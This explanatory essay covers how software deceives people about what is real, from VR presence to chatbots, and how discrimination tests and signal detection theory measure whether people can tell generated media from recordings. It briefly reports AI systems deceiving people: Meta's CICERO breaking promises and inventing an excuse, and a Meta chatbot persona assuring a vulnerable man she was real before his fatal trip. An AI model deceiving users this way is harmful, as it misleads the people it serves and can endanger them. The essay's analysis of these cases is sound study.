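# How software deceives people about what is real, and whether its capacity to do so can be tested

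## What does it mean for software to deceive someone about what is real?

Software can give people false beliefs about where they are, who is talking to them and what has happened. Virtual reality headsets can surround the wearer with a place that does not exist, shifting the scene as their head moves. Generative models produce pictures of people who never lived and video of events that no camera recorded. Chatbots converse like people, an ability that Alan Turing made the basis of his imitation game in 1950. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists call some of these effects "deception", but they do not all use the word for the same ones, and whether a system "can deceive" depends a good deal on which effect is meant.

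Much of the confusion comes from treating a sensation, a judgement about where something came from, and a belief about the world as the same thing. People wearing a headset at the edge of a virtual pit tend to walk around it, and their hearts beat faster, even though they know the floor is solid. Their fear persists, as an optical illusion does after one has measured the lines.

Someone who takes a generated video for a recording makes a different kind of mistake, about how the images were made. This mistake can be harmless, as when a viewer thinks a generated waterfall was filmed. But it can also lead to a larger error. IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dream Woman' With 300,000 Followers Draws a Lonely Bricklayer* (2026) describes a 49-year-old Brazilian man who sold everything and travelled 2,000 kilometres to meet a woman who existed only as the output of an AI system.

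Software can give someone a false belief about the world without a realistic image. Thongbue Wongbandue, a New Jersey man whom the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1180* describes as cognitively impaired, exchanged romantic messages on Facebook with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona made by Meta. According to the Reuters report carried in The Express Tribune's *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), the chatbot repeatedly assured him that she was real, invited him to her apartment and gave an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her, and died after three days on life support. Meta declined to comment on the death, but RNZ (2025) reported its statement that the persona "is not Kendall Jenner", the celebrity who had helped to create an earlier version. That statement concerned the persona's likeness to Jenner, whereas Wongbandue's false belief was that somebody was waiting for him.

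### Presence

Virtual reality researchers call the feeling of being in a virtual place *presence*. Slater (2009), in *Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour*, split it into two illusions. Place illusion is the sense of being in the place the system depicts. Plausibility is the illusion that the events there are really happening. Slater specified for both that the participant "knows for sure" that they are not there and that the events are not occurring.

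Slater and colleagues' *A Separate Reality* (2022) attributes the two illusions to different causes. Place illusion arises when people can use their bodies to perceive in the usual way, such as by turning their heads to look behind them or crouching to see underneath something. A desktop screen cannot produce it in this sense, because turning away from the screen brings the real room back into view. Plausibility depends on whether the environment reacts to the participant, whether anything in it addresses the participant unprompted (a virtual figure smiles, say), and whether a scene that imitates real life matches what the participant knows of it. Some visitors to a virtual Dire Straits concert set in the 1980s noticed that the drummer was off the beat and that nobody in the audience was smoking. Yet people in another simulation accepted without comment a whale swimming between tall buildings.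 Either illusion can occur without the other. A video call is plausible but gives no sense of being in the other person's room, while a crowd of virtual characters who ignore the visitor gives a sense of being in a place but not that anything is happening there.

One of their examples shows why presence is not deception. A metallic-looking cube hangs in the air in front of the participant and suddenly drops. Most people would jump back, even if they never believed there was a cube in the laboratory. Participants in a virtual restaging of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment likewise showed distress at giving shocks to a woman they knew was virtual. Wongbandue, by contrast, was reading text messages and had no illusion of being somewhere else, yet he was wrong about what was real. So a high score on a presence questionnaire is not, on its own, evidence that a system can deceive anyone.

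This distinction is not perfectly clear. In a pilot study of the concert, about half of the 20 participants had experiences such as feeling that audience members were staring at them, which frightened some of the women. Nobody had programmed the audience to stare, although a member might briefly glance at a participant by chance. These participants knew that there was no theatre, but they were mistaken about what the simulation contained. An older definition of presence is also closer to deception. *Achieving Presence through Evoked Reality* quotes Lombard and Ditton's account of presence as an "illusion of non-mediation", in which a person fails to perceive *or* acknowledge that a medium is there. Any absorbed film-goer fails to acknowledge the screen, but failing to perceive that there is one is a real error, and Slater's proviso distinguishes the two.

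### Does deception need a deceiver who means it?

The dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the usual objection that this is too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would count as a deceiver. The traditional definition therefore requires the deceiver to *intentionally* cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver does not have to say anything untrue, or anything at all, since wearing a police uniform can be enough. But an attempt counts as deception only if someone falls for it.

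Some philosophers would loosen the requirement of knowledge. In one of their cases, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in a garden where a shy real one lives. Evelyn sees the fake and phones to say she has seen a rabbit. They argue that Alyce has deceived Evelyn, even though Alyce cannot know which rabbit Evelyn saw. Anyone who slips generated photographs into a stream of real ones is in much the same position.

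When a fraudster uses a program to deceive someone, the fraudster is clearly the deceiver under the traditional definition. It is much less clear who the deceiver is in the case of Big sis Billie. Meta's engineers may never have intended any user to set out for a train, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model can intend anything. Several authors have responded by removing intent from the definition.

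Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), call a system deceptive when it systematically leads others into false beliefs in pursuit of something besides the truth. The system need not have beliefs or goals. A regular pattern of behaviour is enough, provided that optimisation for something other than accuracy explains it. Their main example is CICERO, which Meta trained to play the alliance-building game Diplomacy and to be largely honest while doing so. CICERO made promises to human players while arranging with others to break them. After a ten-minute outage, it told another player that it had been on the phone with a girlfriend. Park and colleagues exclude chatbots' plain errors and deepfakes because neither in itself involves an AI systematically manipulating anyone, although a person who falls for a deepfake still has a false belief.

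A later survey, by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrows from the study of animal signals, where a harmless insect can profit from looking like a wasp. A signal is deceptive, on their account, if three conditions hold:

- the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own;
- the receiver acts reasonably on that belief;
- the action benefits the signaller, or could.

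Ordinary hallucination, where a model produces false text with nothing to gain, does not count as deception under this definition. A hallucination would qualify if the falsehood recurred reliably, became more likely as the model benefited more from it, and measurably changed what people do. An experimenter can check for each of these signs, which makes the definition useful. But it depends on mental states more than its proponents suggest, because its first condition refers to what the signaller believes. Taken literally, that condition even allows a receiver to be deceived into a *true* belief, as long as the signaller believes it is false.

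In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) objects to definitions of this kind by describing a machine that tosses two coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time the output describes a crime and a cover-up, though nothing in the machine makes concealment more likely than admission. Shkolnikov grants that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced a given output. The example seems to me to show something narrower, that we shouldn't conclude too much from a single transcript. Park and colleagues' definition requires a systematic pattern that serves some end, and fair coin tosses don't produce one.

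*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) proposes a definition based on behaviour instead of belief. An algorithm deceives when it causes someone to accept a falsehood that the algorithm itself does not operate on, where to "accept" something means only to act as though it were true. Investigators therefore don't need to establish what anyone believes. But the person who leaps away from the virtual cube is acting as though a cube were falling, and so comes close to counting as deceived despite knowing that the cube is virtual.

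Natale (2024) gives the widest account, in *Digital media and the banalization of deception*. Natale uses "banal deception" for mechanisms so built into a medium that people no longer notice they are deceptive. Cinema makes still pictures appear to move. Siri and Alexa have humanlike, gendered voices. ChatGPT displays its answers word by word, as if someone were spelling them out, which invites users to treat the program as a person. Users of the companion chatbot Replika can become strongly attached to it while well aware that it is software. Natale does not make intent the test because outsiders can seldom trace a feature to a designer's decision, and because it is doubtful whether algorithms have intentions at all. The concept covers influences that the other definitions leave out. However, it also means that someone can be deceived without being mistaken, so an experiment designed to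 detect mistakes will miss much of what Natale describes.

### A film, a magician, a bus stop and a simulation

A film is banal deception by Natale's account but not deception by the others, because the audience knows that it is watching a film. A magic trick is harder to classify. The audience has paid to be fooled and so has no grievance, but it still falsely believes that the coin is in the magician's left hand. Knowing that a trick is under way does little to help people who can't tell which of their beliefs it has made false.

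No buses serve the bus stop outside the Benrath Senior Center in Düsseldorf. Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* explains that its bench and official-looking sign attract patients with dementia who have wandered out and want to go home. They sit and wait until someone gently invites them back inside. This is deception in the traditional sense, because the people responsible intend it. It fits the signalling definition less well, since the patients get most of the benefit, although the home also avoids a police search. The computer scientist Eytan Adar and two colleagues at Microsoft Research, whose work the article describes, distinguish benevolent deception, which helps the user, from malevolent deception, which helps the system's owner at the user's expense. That distinction bears on whether the bus stop is justified, but the patients are deceived in either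 case.

According to the philosopher David Chalmers, a user who has chosen to enter a simulation need not be under any illusion. Chalmers (2018) argues in *The Virtual and the Real* that virtual objects are real digital objects, which exist in a computer and have effects. What a person perceives them *as* depends on what the person knows. Chalmers illustrates this in *Spatial Illusions* with a rear-view mirror. A driver who looks into it sees cars behind her, not small cars ahead, because she knows it is a mirror. Someone who does not know that a room contains a mirror sees objects beyond the glass that are not there. In the same way, an experienced user correctly perceives virtual things in a virtual space, while a person who does not know about the headset mistakes them for physical things in the room.

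In *Chalmers on virtual reality*, Steffen Koch argues that this realism is too permissive. Chalmers offers five marks of the real: existence, causal power, independence of anyone's mind, being as it seems, and being a genuine instance of its kind. He concedes that virtual objects generally lack the last. Koch replies that two people dressed up as Gandalf and Frodo also have the other four. They exist, they affect things, they do not vanish when a bystander looks away, and adults do not mistake them for a wizard and a hobbit. Since everyone agrees that Gandalf is a fiction, Koch concludes that four marks cannot be enough and that a virtual Coke is better seen as a fiction too.

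Koch seems to have the stronger argument, but whether software deceives someone does not depend on whether a virtual Coke is a digital object or a fictional one. Either way, users are mistaken if they take it for a drink, but not if they know it is virtual. They could be mistaken in this way even if the imitation were perfect. According to *The Virtual Isn't Real*, a holographic tiger is a kind of hologram and not a kind of tiger, whether or not the onlooker can tell.

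The hardest case Chalmers (2023) raises in *thoughts on virtual and augmented reality* is a headset that mixes camera images of the room with virtual objects so well that nobody can tell them apart. He allows that a naive user may have the illusion that physical objects are present. An expert avoids this false belief by seeing each thing neutrally, as physical-or-virtual, but still can't tell which chair will bear her weight. Chalmers recommends that virtual objects always be distinguishable from physical ones.

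### Capacity, propensity and efficacy

The dispute over intent matters for assigning blame, but an experimenter can study how software affects people's beliefs without settling it, by measuring three narrower things. *Deceptive capacity* is what a system can make people falsely believe under stated conditions, whether or not it normally does so. *Propensity* is how often the system attempts deception or manipulation in a given setting. *Efficacy* is how much an attempt changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group.

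An invented example shows how propensity, capacity and efficacy differ. A company's customer-service chatbot, under its normal instructions, claims to be human in 2 conversations out of 1,000. Testers then instruct it to pose as an employee called Anna, and 700 of the next 1,000 customers come away believing that they talked to a person. Another 1,000 customers talk to the same chatbot, which is just as friendly but doesn't claim to be anybody, and 650 of them believe the same thing. The propensity is 0.2%, and a company that measured only this would conclude that it had nothing to worry about. Yet the capacity is considerable, since under these conditions the chatbot can leave 70% of customers with a false belief. The efficacy of the lie itself is only five percentage points, because most customers assumed they were talking to a person without being told so.

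Shkolnikov makes a related distinction between being able to deceive and choosing to do so. Shkolnikov discusses experiments by Thilo Hagendorff in which newer language models did better than older ones on tasks that call for misleading another agent, but the prompts supplied that aim. The results are evidence about ability, and offer little evidence about how often a model would adopt such an aim unprompted.

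The definition of capacity needs the words "under stated conditions" because whether something deceives depends partly on who encounters it. The sign at Benrath can deceive a patient with dementia but not the nurse who comes out to fetch him. A figure for what a system can make people believe is therefore incomplete without details of who those people were, what they already knew, and what they had been told to expect.

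## How do you test whether people can tell the artificial from the real?

The most direct way to measure how well software can deceive people is a *discrimination test*. The experimenter shows people real and artificial things, asks which are which, and compares their score with the *chance level*, the score that guessing would produce. Turing's imitation game is roughly such a test, using conversation instead of objects, and researchers in computer graphics borrowed the idea.

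### A pyramid in a box

In McGuigan's *Graphics Turing Test* (2006), a person views and interacts with a scene that is either real or computed. The system passes if the person can do no better than random guessing at telling which it is. McGuigan suggested two set-ups. In one, the person watches a screen while operating a robot arm, which may be a physical arm somewhere else or a simulated one. In the other, the person sits in either a moving vehicle or a motion simulator, with screens for windows. The person may wear an eye patch, because graphics could not easily imitate what two eyes see together.

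McGuigan wanted to measure computing power, not deception. One processor had taken two hours to render each frame of a photorealistic Parthenon, so showing it at 30 frames a second would have needed 216,000 such processors. The definition includes interaction because it demands this kind of speed. A computer given hours could already produce a convincing still, but when someone moves the robot arm, the system must compute the new view at once, and any delay or mistake is a clue that the scene is artificial.

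Six years later, Borg, Johansen and colleagues (2012), in *Practical Implementation of a Graphics Turing Test*, ran a much narrower version using a box, a lamp and a 22-inch monitor. The far end of the box, two metres from the viewer, held either a blue cardboard pyramid or the monitor displaying a virtual copy of it. The researchers told participants that one was real, showed them both, and asked which was the real one.

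Most of the design effort went into removing cues that could give the monitor away. Participants looked with one eye through a hole 2.1 cm wide, so they could not judge depth by comparing two eyes' views or by moving their heads. The monitor was two metres away, too far for them to make out its pixels. They had to stay about 10 cm back from the hole in a bright room and had only ten seconds to look, so their eyes could not adapt to the dark enough for them to notice that the monitor's black was not quite black. The researchers chose cardboard and styrofoam because monitors reproduce shiny surfaces poorly.

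Eight people gave five answers each about the pyramid, and 22 of the 40 were right. With a styrofoam sphere, eight people got 25 of 40 right. Borg and colleagues counted both as passes, but their pass mark was much more lenient than McGuigan's. They required only evidence that people mistake the virtual object for the real one more than 19% of the time, which with 40 answers means at least 13 mistakes. A virtual pyramid could therefore pass even if 27 of the 40 answers were right. Someone guessing would score that high only about 2% of the time, so the result would be good evidence that people can tell the virtual pyramid from the real one at least sometimes. Borg and colleagues justified the mark with Turing's remark that a considerable proportion of a jury must be taken in. That is a reasonable standard for whether something often fools people, but not for whether it is indistinguishable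 from the real thing.

Participants also tended to be consistently right or consistently wrong, as Borg and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who is wrong five times in a row may well have noticed a difference between the two pyramids but drawn the wrong conclusion from it about which one is real.

Borg, Johansen and colleagues replaced the pyramid with a white plastic propeller in their follow-up study, *Using a Graphics Turing Test to Evaluate the Effect of Frame Rate*. While the propeller stood still, ten men got 25 of 50 answers right, which is chance level. The researchers then set it turning and tested 40 people. At 60 frames a second, 15 and 17 of the 40 took the virtual propeller for the real one at the two slowest speeds, which was enough to pass. Only 8 did when the faster of those speeds was doubled. At 30 frames a second, there were never more than 10 mistakes. The restricted test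 thus let the researchers identify the conditions under which a monitor that passed with a still object failed with a moving one.

Better equipment can restore some of the cues that the box removes. Zhong, Jindal and colleagues (2021), in *Reproducing Reality with a High-Dynamic-Range Multi-Focal Stereo Display*, built a display that gives each eye its own view and lets the viewer focus at different depths. Participants comparing a virtual object with its physical counterpart detected the discrepancy with a probability of 0.44. In a two-way choice, someone who sees the difference on 44% of trials and guesses on the rest will be right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone.

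### What participants know and what they do

Johanson (2015), in *The Turing Test for Telepresence*, proposed a test with far fewer restrictions, for videoconferencing systems that aim to make people feel they are in the same room. A participant talks with two people, one physically present and the other appearing through the system, and the system passes if participants cannot tell which is which. Johanson wanted to work out what the equipment would have to do. At two metres, for instance, people using both eyes should be able to detect differences in depth of about a centimetre, so they could notice the lack of depth in a flat picture of a face.

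In a free conversation, unlike in a test with a pyramid, a participant who knows the purpose can find out whether the other person is remote by asking them to clap on cue and listening for the delay, or simply by asking what city they are in. Johanson therefore recommended that participants hold an ordinary conversation without knowing what is being tested. The experimenter would explain the purpose afterwards and ask who had seemed remote.

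Most studies of generated media use a simpler format, in which people judge one item at a time. It is cheap to run and resembles everyday viewing, where someone scrolling past a generated video has no genuine one beside it for comparison. But people's answers depend partly on how much evidence they want before calling something fake. *Synthetic Realities* (2026), in which 87 people judged video clips, reports that they consistently leaned towards answering "AI". Scores also depend on which answers are allowed. Reviewers in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) could choose "Uncertain", which the researchers did not count as correct, so a cautious reviewer scored lower than one who guessed.

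When participants must choose between a real item and an artificial one, they only need to decide which looks more real. They don't need to decide how real an item must look to count as real, as they would if they judged it alone. Free interaction gives participants more evidence than either format, but no two of them take quite the same test.

All these formats except Johanson's blind version tell people that some of what they see may be fake. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, used an eye tracker to test what difference this makes. Forty people watched 20 five-second clips to describe them, then 20 more to spot the AI-generated ones. During the second task, their eyes rested on each point more briefly and made longer jumps across the screen. One generated clip showed a balloon bursting beside an apparatus in which one stick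 became two. People describing the clips looked mostly at the balloon, whereas people looking for fakes paid more attention to the stick. Everybody did the detection task second, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change, but they would not easily explain the shift in attention from the balloon to the stick. As *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) points out, people usually look at an online image for a fraction of a second and have no particular reason to doubt it.

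Researchers can avoid making people suspicious by showing them a deepfake without warning them. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 354 people in Britain four genuine clips of Tom Cruise and one deepfake, without mentioning deepfakes, and then asked whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary. In this group 32.9% said yes, but so did 34.1% of another 361 people who saw five genuine clips, so the first figure is not evidence that people noticed the deepfake. In both groups, the clip people most often picked out as odd was genuine.

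A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five clips was a deepfake. Only 21.6% selected the deepfake and nothing else, and 45% selected more than one clip. The first figure is close to the 20% expected from picking one clip at random, but it understates people's ability. Selecting two clips was reasonable because the warning said "at least one", yet Lewis and colleagues counted it as a failure even if one of the two was the deepfake. Among people who selected exactly one clip, 39.3% chose correctly, about twice the chance level. The warned viewers therefore had some ability to find the deepfake, though they also often suspected real clips.

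Covert tests also have drawbacks. Asking about anything "out of the ordinary" is vague. The tests need *naive participants*, people unaware that a deception is being tested. Each person can be naive only once, because after answering they know what the experiment is about. Collecting a thousand naive answers therefore takes a thousand people, while a conventional test can collect a thousand answers from fifty.

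The proportion of fakes also differs between tests and everyday life. Testers often make half the items artificial. Lewis and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why this matters. A viewer might correctly judge 65% of both genuine and fake clips. If 1 clip in 100 is fake, then out of 10,000 clips this viewer flags as fake 65 of the 100 fakes and 3,465 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged clips are fake, although the same viewer would score 65% in the laboratory.

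### Sensitivity and bias

People in the Lewis experiment who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but they were not significantly more likely to do so when there was a deepfake to find. A good test therefore has to distinguish greater suspicion from better detection.

The usual tool is signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain in detail. The theory supposes that every clip gives the viewer an impression of realness, stronger on average for genuine clips but varying from one to the next. The viewer answers "real" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. A "hit" here means calling a genuine clip real, and a "false alarm" means calling a generated clip real. Sensitivity is then

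d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The result is the distance between the average impressions that the two kinds of clip make, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell them apart at all. The threshold has its own measure, c, which is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. A negative c indicates a *response bias* towards "real", and a positive one a bias towards "fake".

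Suppose that two judges each see 100 genuine clips and 100 generated ones:

| | Trusting judge | Suspicious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clips called real | 90 | 50 |
| Generated clips called real | 50 | 10 |
| Correct answers | 140 of 200 (70%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| c | −0.64 | +0.64 |

The judges have the same accuracy and the same sensitivity, but half of the fakes fool the trusting judge and only a tenth fool the suspicious one. Their answers would therefore give very different estimates of how often a video generator deceives people. The suspicious judge catches more fakes but also rejects half of the genuine footage. Bias lowers both judges' accuracy by a few points, since an unbiased judge with the same d′ would get about 74% right.

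The formula assumes that both sets of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers alone cannot show whether they do, so testing this requires participants to rate their confidence. Stanislaw and Todorov also give a conversion between formats, which shows that scores on single items and on pairs are not directly comparable. An unbiased viewer with a d′ of 1 gets 69% right when judging items singly and 76% when choosing between two. A generator can therefore seem to improve just because its makers switched from testing pairs to testing single clips.

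### The Runway study

In January 2026 the company Runway tested its own video model, Gen-4.5, and announced that fewer than 10% of people could tell its output from real video. According to Runway's *The Turing Reel*, 1,043 people each judged 20 five-second clips, ten real and ten generated. The model generated each of its clips from the first frame of a real one, which made its task easier. Runway generated each clip only once and did not discard the bad ones, which makes the results more credible because discarding them would have favored its model.

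Participants gave the right answer 57.1% of the time. Runway classed someone as able to tell if they got at least 15 of the 20 answers right, and 99 people (9.5%) did. This threshold is meant to exclude lucky guessers. Someone guessing with a 50% chance of being right on each answer would reach it 2.07% of the time.

The mark of 15 correct answers out of 20 also excludes most people with a modest ability. Someone who is right 57.1% of the time has only an 8% chance of reaching it. If all 1,043 participants had had that ability, about 83 would have qualified, which is close to the 99 who did. Even someone who is right 70% of the time would miss the mark more often than not. If each person had watched 200 clips instead of 20, with the same standard of statistical significance, about 60% of people with 57.1% accuracy would have qualified. The claim that over 90% of participants could not reliably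 tell the artificial from the real is therefore partly a result of the test being so short.

The combined score, however, was 57.1%, which is too high to be explained by guessing. Together the participants made 20,860 judgements. If these were all independent, guessing would produce a score within 0.7 points of 50% about 95% of the time. They are not independent, because each person made 20 of them and some people are more observant than others. But even in the most extreme case, where each person got all 20 right or all 20 wrong, the study would contain 1,043 independent answers, and 57.1% would still be more than four standard errors above chance.

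The clips are a bigger worry because Runway does not say how many different ones it used, and a few unconvincing clips can raise the average score considerably. If everyone recognised three clips in a set of twenty and guessed at the other seventeen, the overall score would be 57.5%. The clips evidently varied, since scores ranged from 45–47% for animals and architecture to 58–65% for videos of people. The pooled figure is good evidence that participants could tell some of these clips from real ones, but much weaker evidence that they could do the same with other videos from the same model.

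Runway took people's similar scores on real clips (58.0%) and generated ones (56.1%) as a sign that they had no systematic detection strategy. This seems to be a misreading, because a viewer with an excellent strategy could also score equally well on both. The scores give a d′ of about 0.36, which means that viewers had a weak ability to tell the clips apart, and a c very close to zero, which means that they hardly leaned towards either answer.

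### When is a fake indistinguishable?

Even if Runway's participants had scored 50%, that would not have shown that nobody could tell the difference. The ten men who looked at the motionless propeller got half of their 50 answers right, but even if every answer was independent, that result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 38% to 62%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons between AI models: with a small enough evaluation, "nothing is detectable". A company that wanted its fakes to seem undetectable could therefore test them on very few people.

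Very large studies have the reverse problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that with over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect will differ significantly from chance. If enough people took McGuigan's test, a video generator whose output they recognised 50.8% of the time would fail, though hardly anyone would call its videos unconvincing.

To avoid this problem, the tester decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, which is called the *equivalence margin*. The tester then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the true score is below the margin's upper limit and another to show that it is above the lower limit. The tester can claim that people are practically unable to tell the difference only if both tests succeed. If the study is too small, the result will be inconclusive.

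In *BEAGLE*, Wang, Cohn and colleagues (2026) used this method to test software that imitates students learning to program. They showed 71 people step-by-step replays of code, some by real students and some by the software, and collected 852 judgements. Participants were right 52.8% of the time and were biased towards answering "real" (c = −0.24). An ordinary test against chance gave p = 0.053, and one more correct answer would have made the result significant at the usual threshold. Their equivalence test is more informative, since one answer out of 852 should not decide whether the software was convincing. The estimated d′ was 0.15, and the test showed that it lay within ±0.3 (p = 0.038), which for an unbiased judge means an accuracy of at most about 56%.

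Two things weaken the result. First, the paper gives no sign that Wang and colleagues fixed the margin before seeing the data. A margin chosen afterwards can be made just wide enough for the test to succeed, so *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses such margins only to bound how large an effect could be, not to declare equivalence. Second, their standard error of 0.087 is what 852 independent judgements would produce, but each participant made twelve, so the judgements may not be independent. If allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.10, the claim of equivalence would no longer be significant.

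How wide the margin should be is a practical choice that depends on how the result will be used. Borg and colleagues in effect accepted any accuracy below 81%, which in a two-way choice corresponds to a d′ of about 1.24, four times the margin in the programming study. That may be enough for a designer who wants to know whether a virtual object is roughly convincing. A bank deciding whether its staff can trust a face on a video call would want a much narrower margin, which requires more judgements. To have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy lies within five percentage points of 50%, a tester needs about 860 independent judgements, even if everyone is guessing.

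Food testers face the same problem, since a company that changes a recipe may want evidence that customers will not notice. ASTM's *E1885-04* (2004), a standard for sensory tests, calls the danger of overlooking a real difference the beta risk. ISO's *Sensory analysis* (2021) gives separate procedures for showing that two products differ and for showing that they are similar, and its latest edition extends them beyond food and drink. It describes the triangle test, in which a person receives three samples, two of them alike, and picks the odd one out. The person doesn't have to say which sample is the original, so the test would also detect people who see a difference between a real pyramid and a virtual one but mistake which is which.

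## Can people still tell generated images and video from recordings?

People can usually tell generated video from recordings somewhat better than by guessing, though some large studies of still faces found no such ability. But published scores range from 49% to 87.5% correct, and some of the more pessimistic conclusions are based only on how many fakes people caught, not on how many real items they mistook for fakes.

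### How generators learn, and what they still get wrong

Older face generators, called generative adversarial networks (GANs), consist of two neural networks trained against each other. One generates images, and the other classifies images as generated or photographic. Both improve until the second can no longer reliably pick out the generated images. The training is in effect a discrimination test that a machine takes a vast number of times.

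Most current image and video generators use diffusion. Developers add random noise to real pictures or clips and train a network to remove it, usually with a caption as a guide. To make something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Video models often process a whole clip together in compressed form, which helps keep details such as faces and shadows consistent between frames. A text-to-video model generates the entire scene from a description, while an image-to-video model only has to continue a picture it is given, often a real photograph.

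Either kind of training teaches a network how recordings usually look, but not directly what a knife weighs or what is inside a tomato. Mistakes therefore tend to appear where things move, touch or make a noise. *VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a generated tomato that kept its shape after being sliced, and a knife that went into the hand of the person cutting a fruit. Sora 2, OpenAI's video model, often added human speech to clips that should have contained only the sound of cutting or squeezing. *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tracked viewers' eyes and found that errors in the movement of living things drew more attention than distorted textures.

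### From chance level to 64%

The usual baseline is *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which asked 1,276 people to classify images, silent video, sound recordings and video with sound as authentic or synthetic. The survey looked like a social media feed, and participants were asked to go at their normal browsing pace. They were right 51.2% of the time, and those who said they knew a lot about deepfakes did hardly better than those who had never heard of them. Participants correctly judged 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those containing anything synthetic, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.09.

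When Cooke and colleagues added sound to 30 of the silent videos, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 55.9%. The sound may have exposed some fakes, but the number of possible answers also rose from two to four, since the picture, the sound, both or neither could be synthetic. Guessing would not necessarily produce the same score with and without sound.

In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 students 200 faces each. Half were photographs and half came from Nvidia's image generator StyleGAN2, after the researchers had removed images with visible flaws. The students judged 67% of the photographs and 69% of the generated faces to be real, for an overall accuracy of 49%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people were 54% accurate on a deliberately difficult set of photographs and Midjourney images.

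Another 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes made with techniques such as face swapping. They correctly judged 75% of the real clips and 50% of the fakes. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues plausibly suggest that movement gives people more clues. But the faces and the videos also came from different kinds of generator, and the video dataset dates from 2020, so the students may have found the videos easier to judge because the fakes were worse.

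Some people still do better than chance at identifying the output of more recent generators. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time.

The subtitle of Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". An estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second silent clips of people speaking in public. They recognised 52.6% of the generated clips, which Shykula and colleagues describe as "barely above chance". (Their breakdown by generator adds up to 51.1%, a difference too small to matter here.)

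The share of generated clips that these viewers caught should be compared with the 24% of real clips they also called fake, not with 50%. Viewers who couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have called both fake at about the same rate, but these viewers called generated clips fake more than twice as often as real ones. Their average accuracy over both kinds was 64%, and their d′ was 0.77, about double that of the participants in Runway's study. They missed many fakes partly because they were reluctant to call anything fake.

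Shykula and colleagues make the right comparison for one generator, LTX 2.3, in its image-to-video mode. Viewers identified 25.2% of its clips as generated, so they apparently could not distinguish them from real ones. With only 107 judgements, though, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell them apart. At the other extreme, viewers identified 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine.

The table puts the studies on a common scale. The last two columns use pooled percentages, so they can differ slightly from averages of values calculated for each person. A negative c means people leaned towards answering "real".

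| Study and material | Real items judged correctly | Generated items judged correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 64.6% | 38.8% | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, still faces | 67% | 31% | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, video | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| *Synthetic Realities*, video | 64% | 57% | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| Xue and colleagues, video | 63.5% | 61.5% | 0.64 | −0.03 |
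| Shykula and colleagues, video | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.77 | −0.32 |

Half the clips in *Synthetic Realities* were generated, and participants answered "AI" for about 46% of all the clips, so the totals don't support the paper's report of a bias towards that answer. Participants were suspicious of some real footage, though, and judged only 48% of the real nature scenes correctly.

### Why the studies disagree

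The generator matters a great deal. *Synthetic Realities* compared three techniques using 36 silent clips of roughly 8 to 12 seconds. Participants recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips. Combined with their 64% on real footage, these scores give

d′ = z(0.64) − z(0.21) = 0.36 + 0.81 ≈ 1.16 for image-to-video

d′ = z(0.64) − z(0.57) = 0.36 − 0.18 ≈ 0.18 for text-to-video.

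The difference is large, but each technique used a different model. Veo 3 made the text-to-video clips, and Lightricks's LTX Video made the image-to-video ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether image-to-video fakes are easier to detect in general or whether LTX Video was the weaker model.

DF26's results fit the second explanation better. For each of two open-source models, its viewers caught a smaller share of image-to-video clips than of text-to-video clips, and for a third they caught a slightly larger share. The image-to-video clips they could not tell from real ones came from LTX 2.3, a later Lightricks model released in March 2026. Viewers thus caught 79% of the clips from one Lightricks model and 25% of those from its successor. The scenes and clip lengths also differed, so the change of model may not explain the whole gap.

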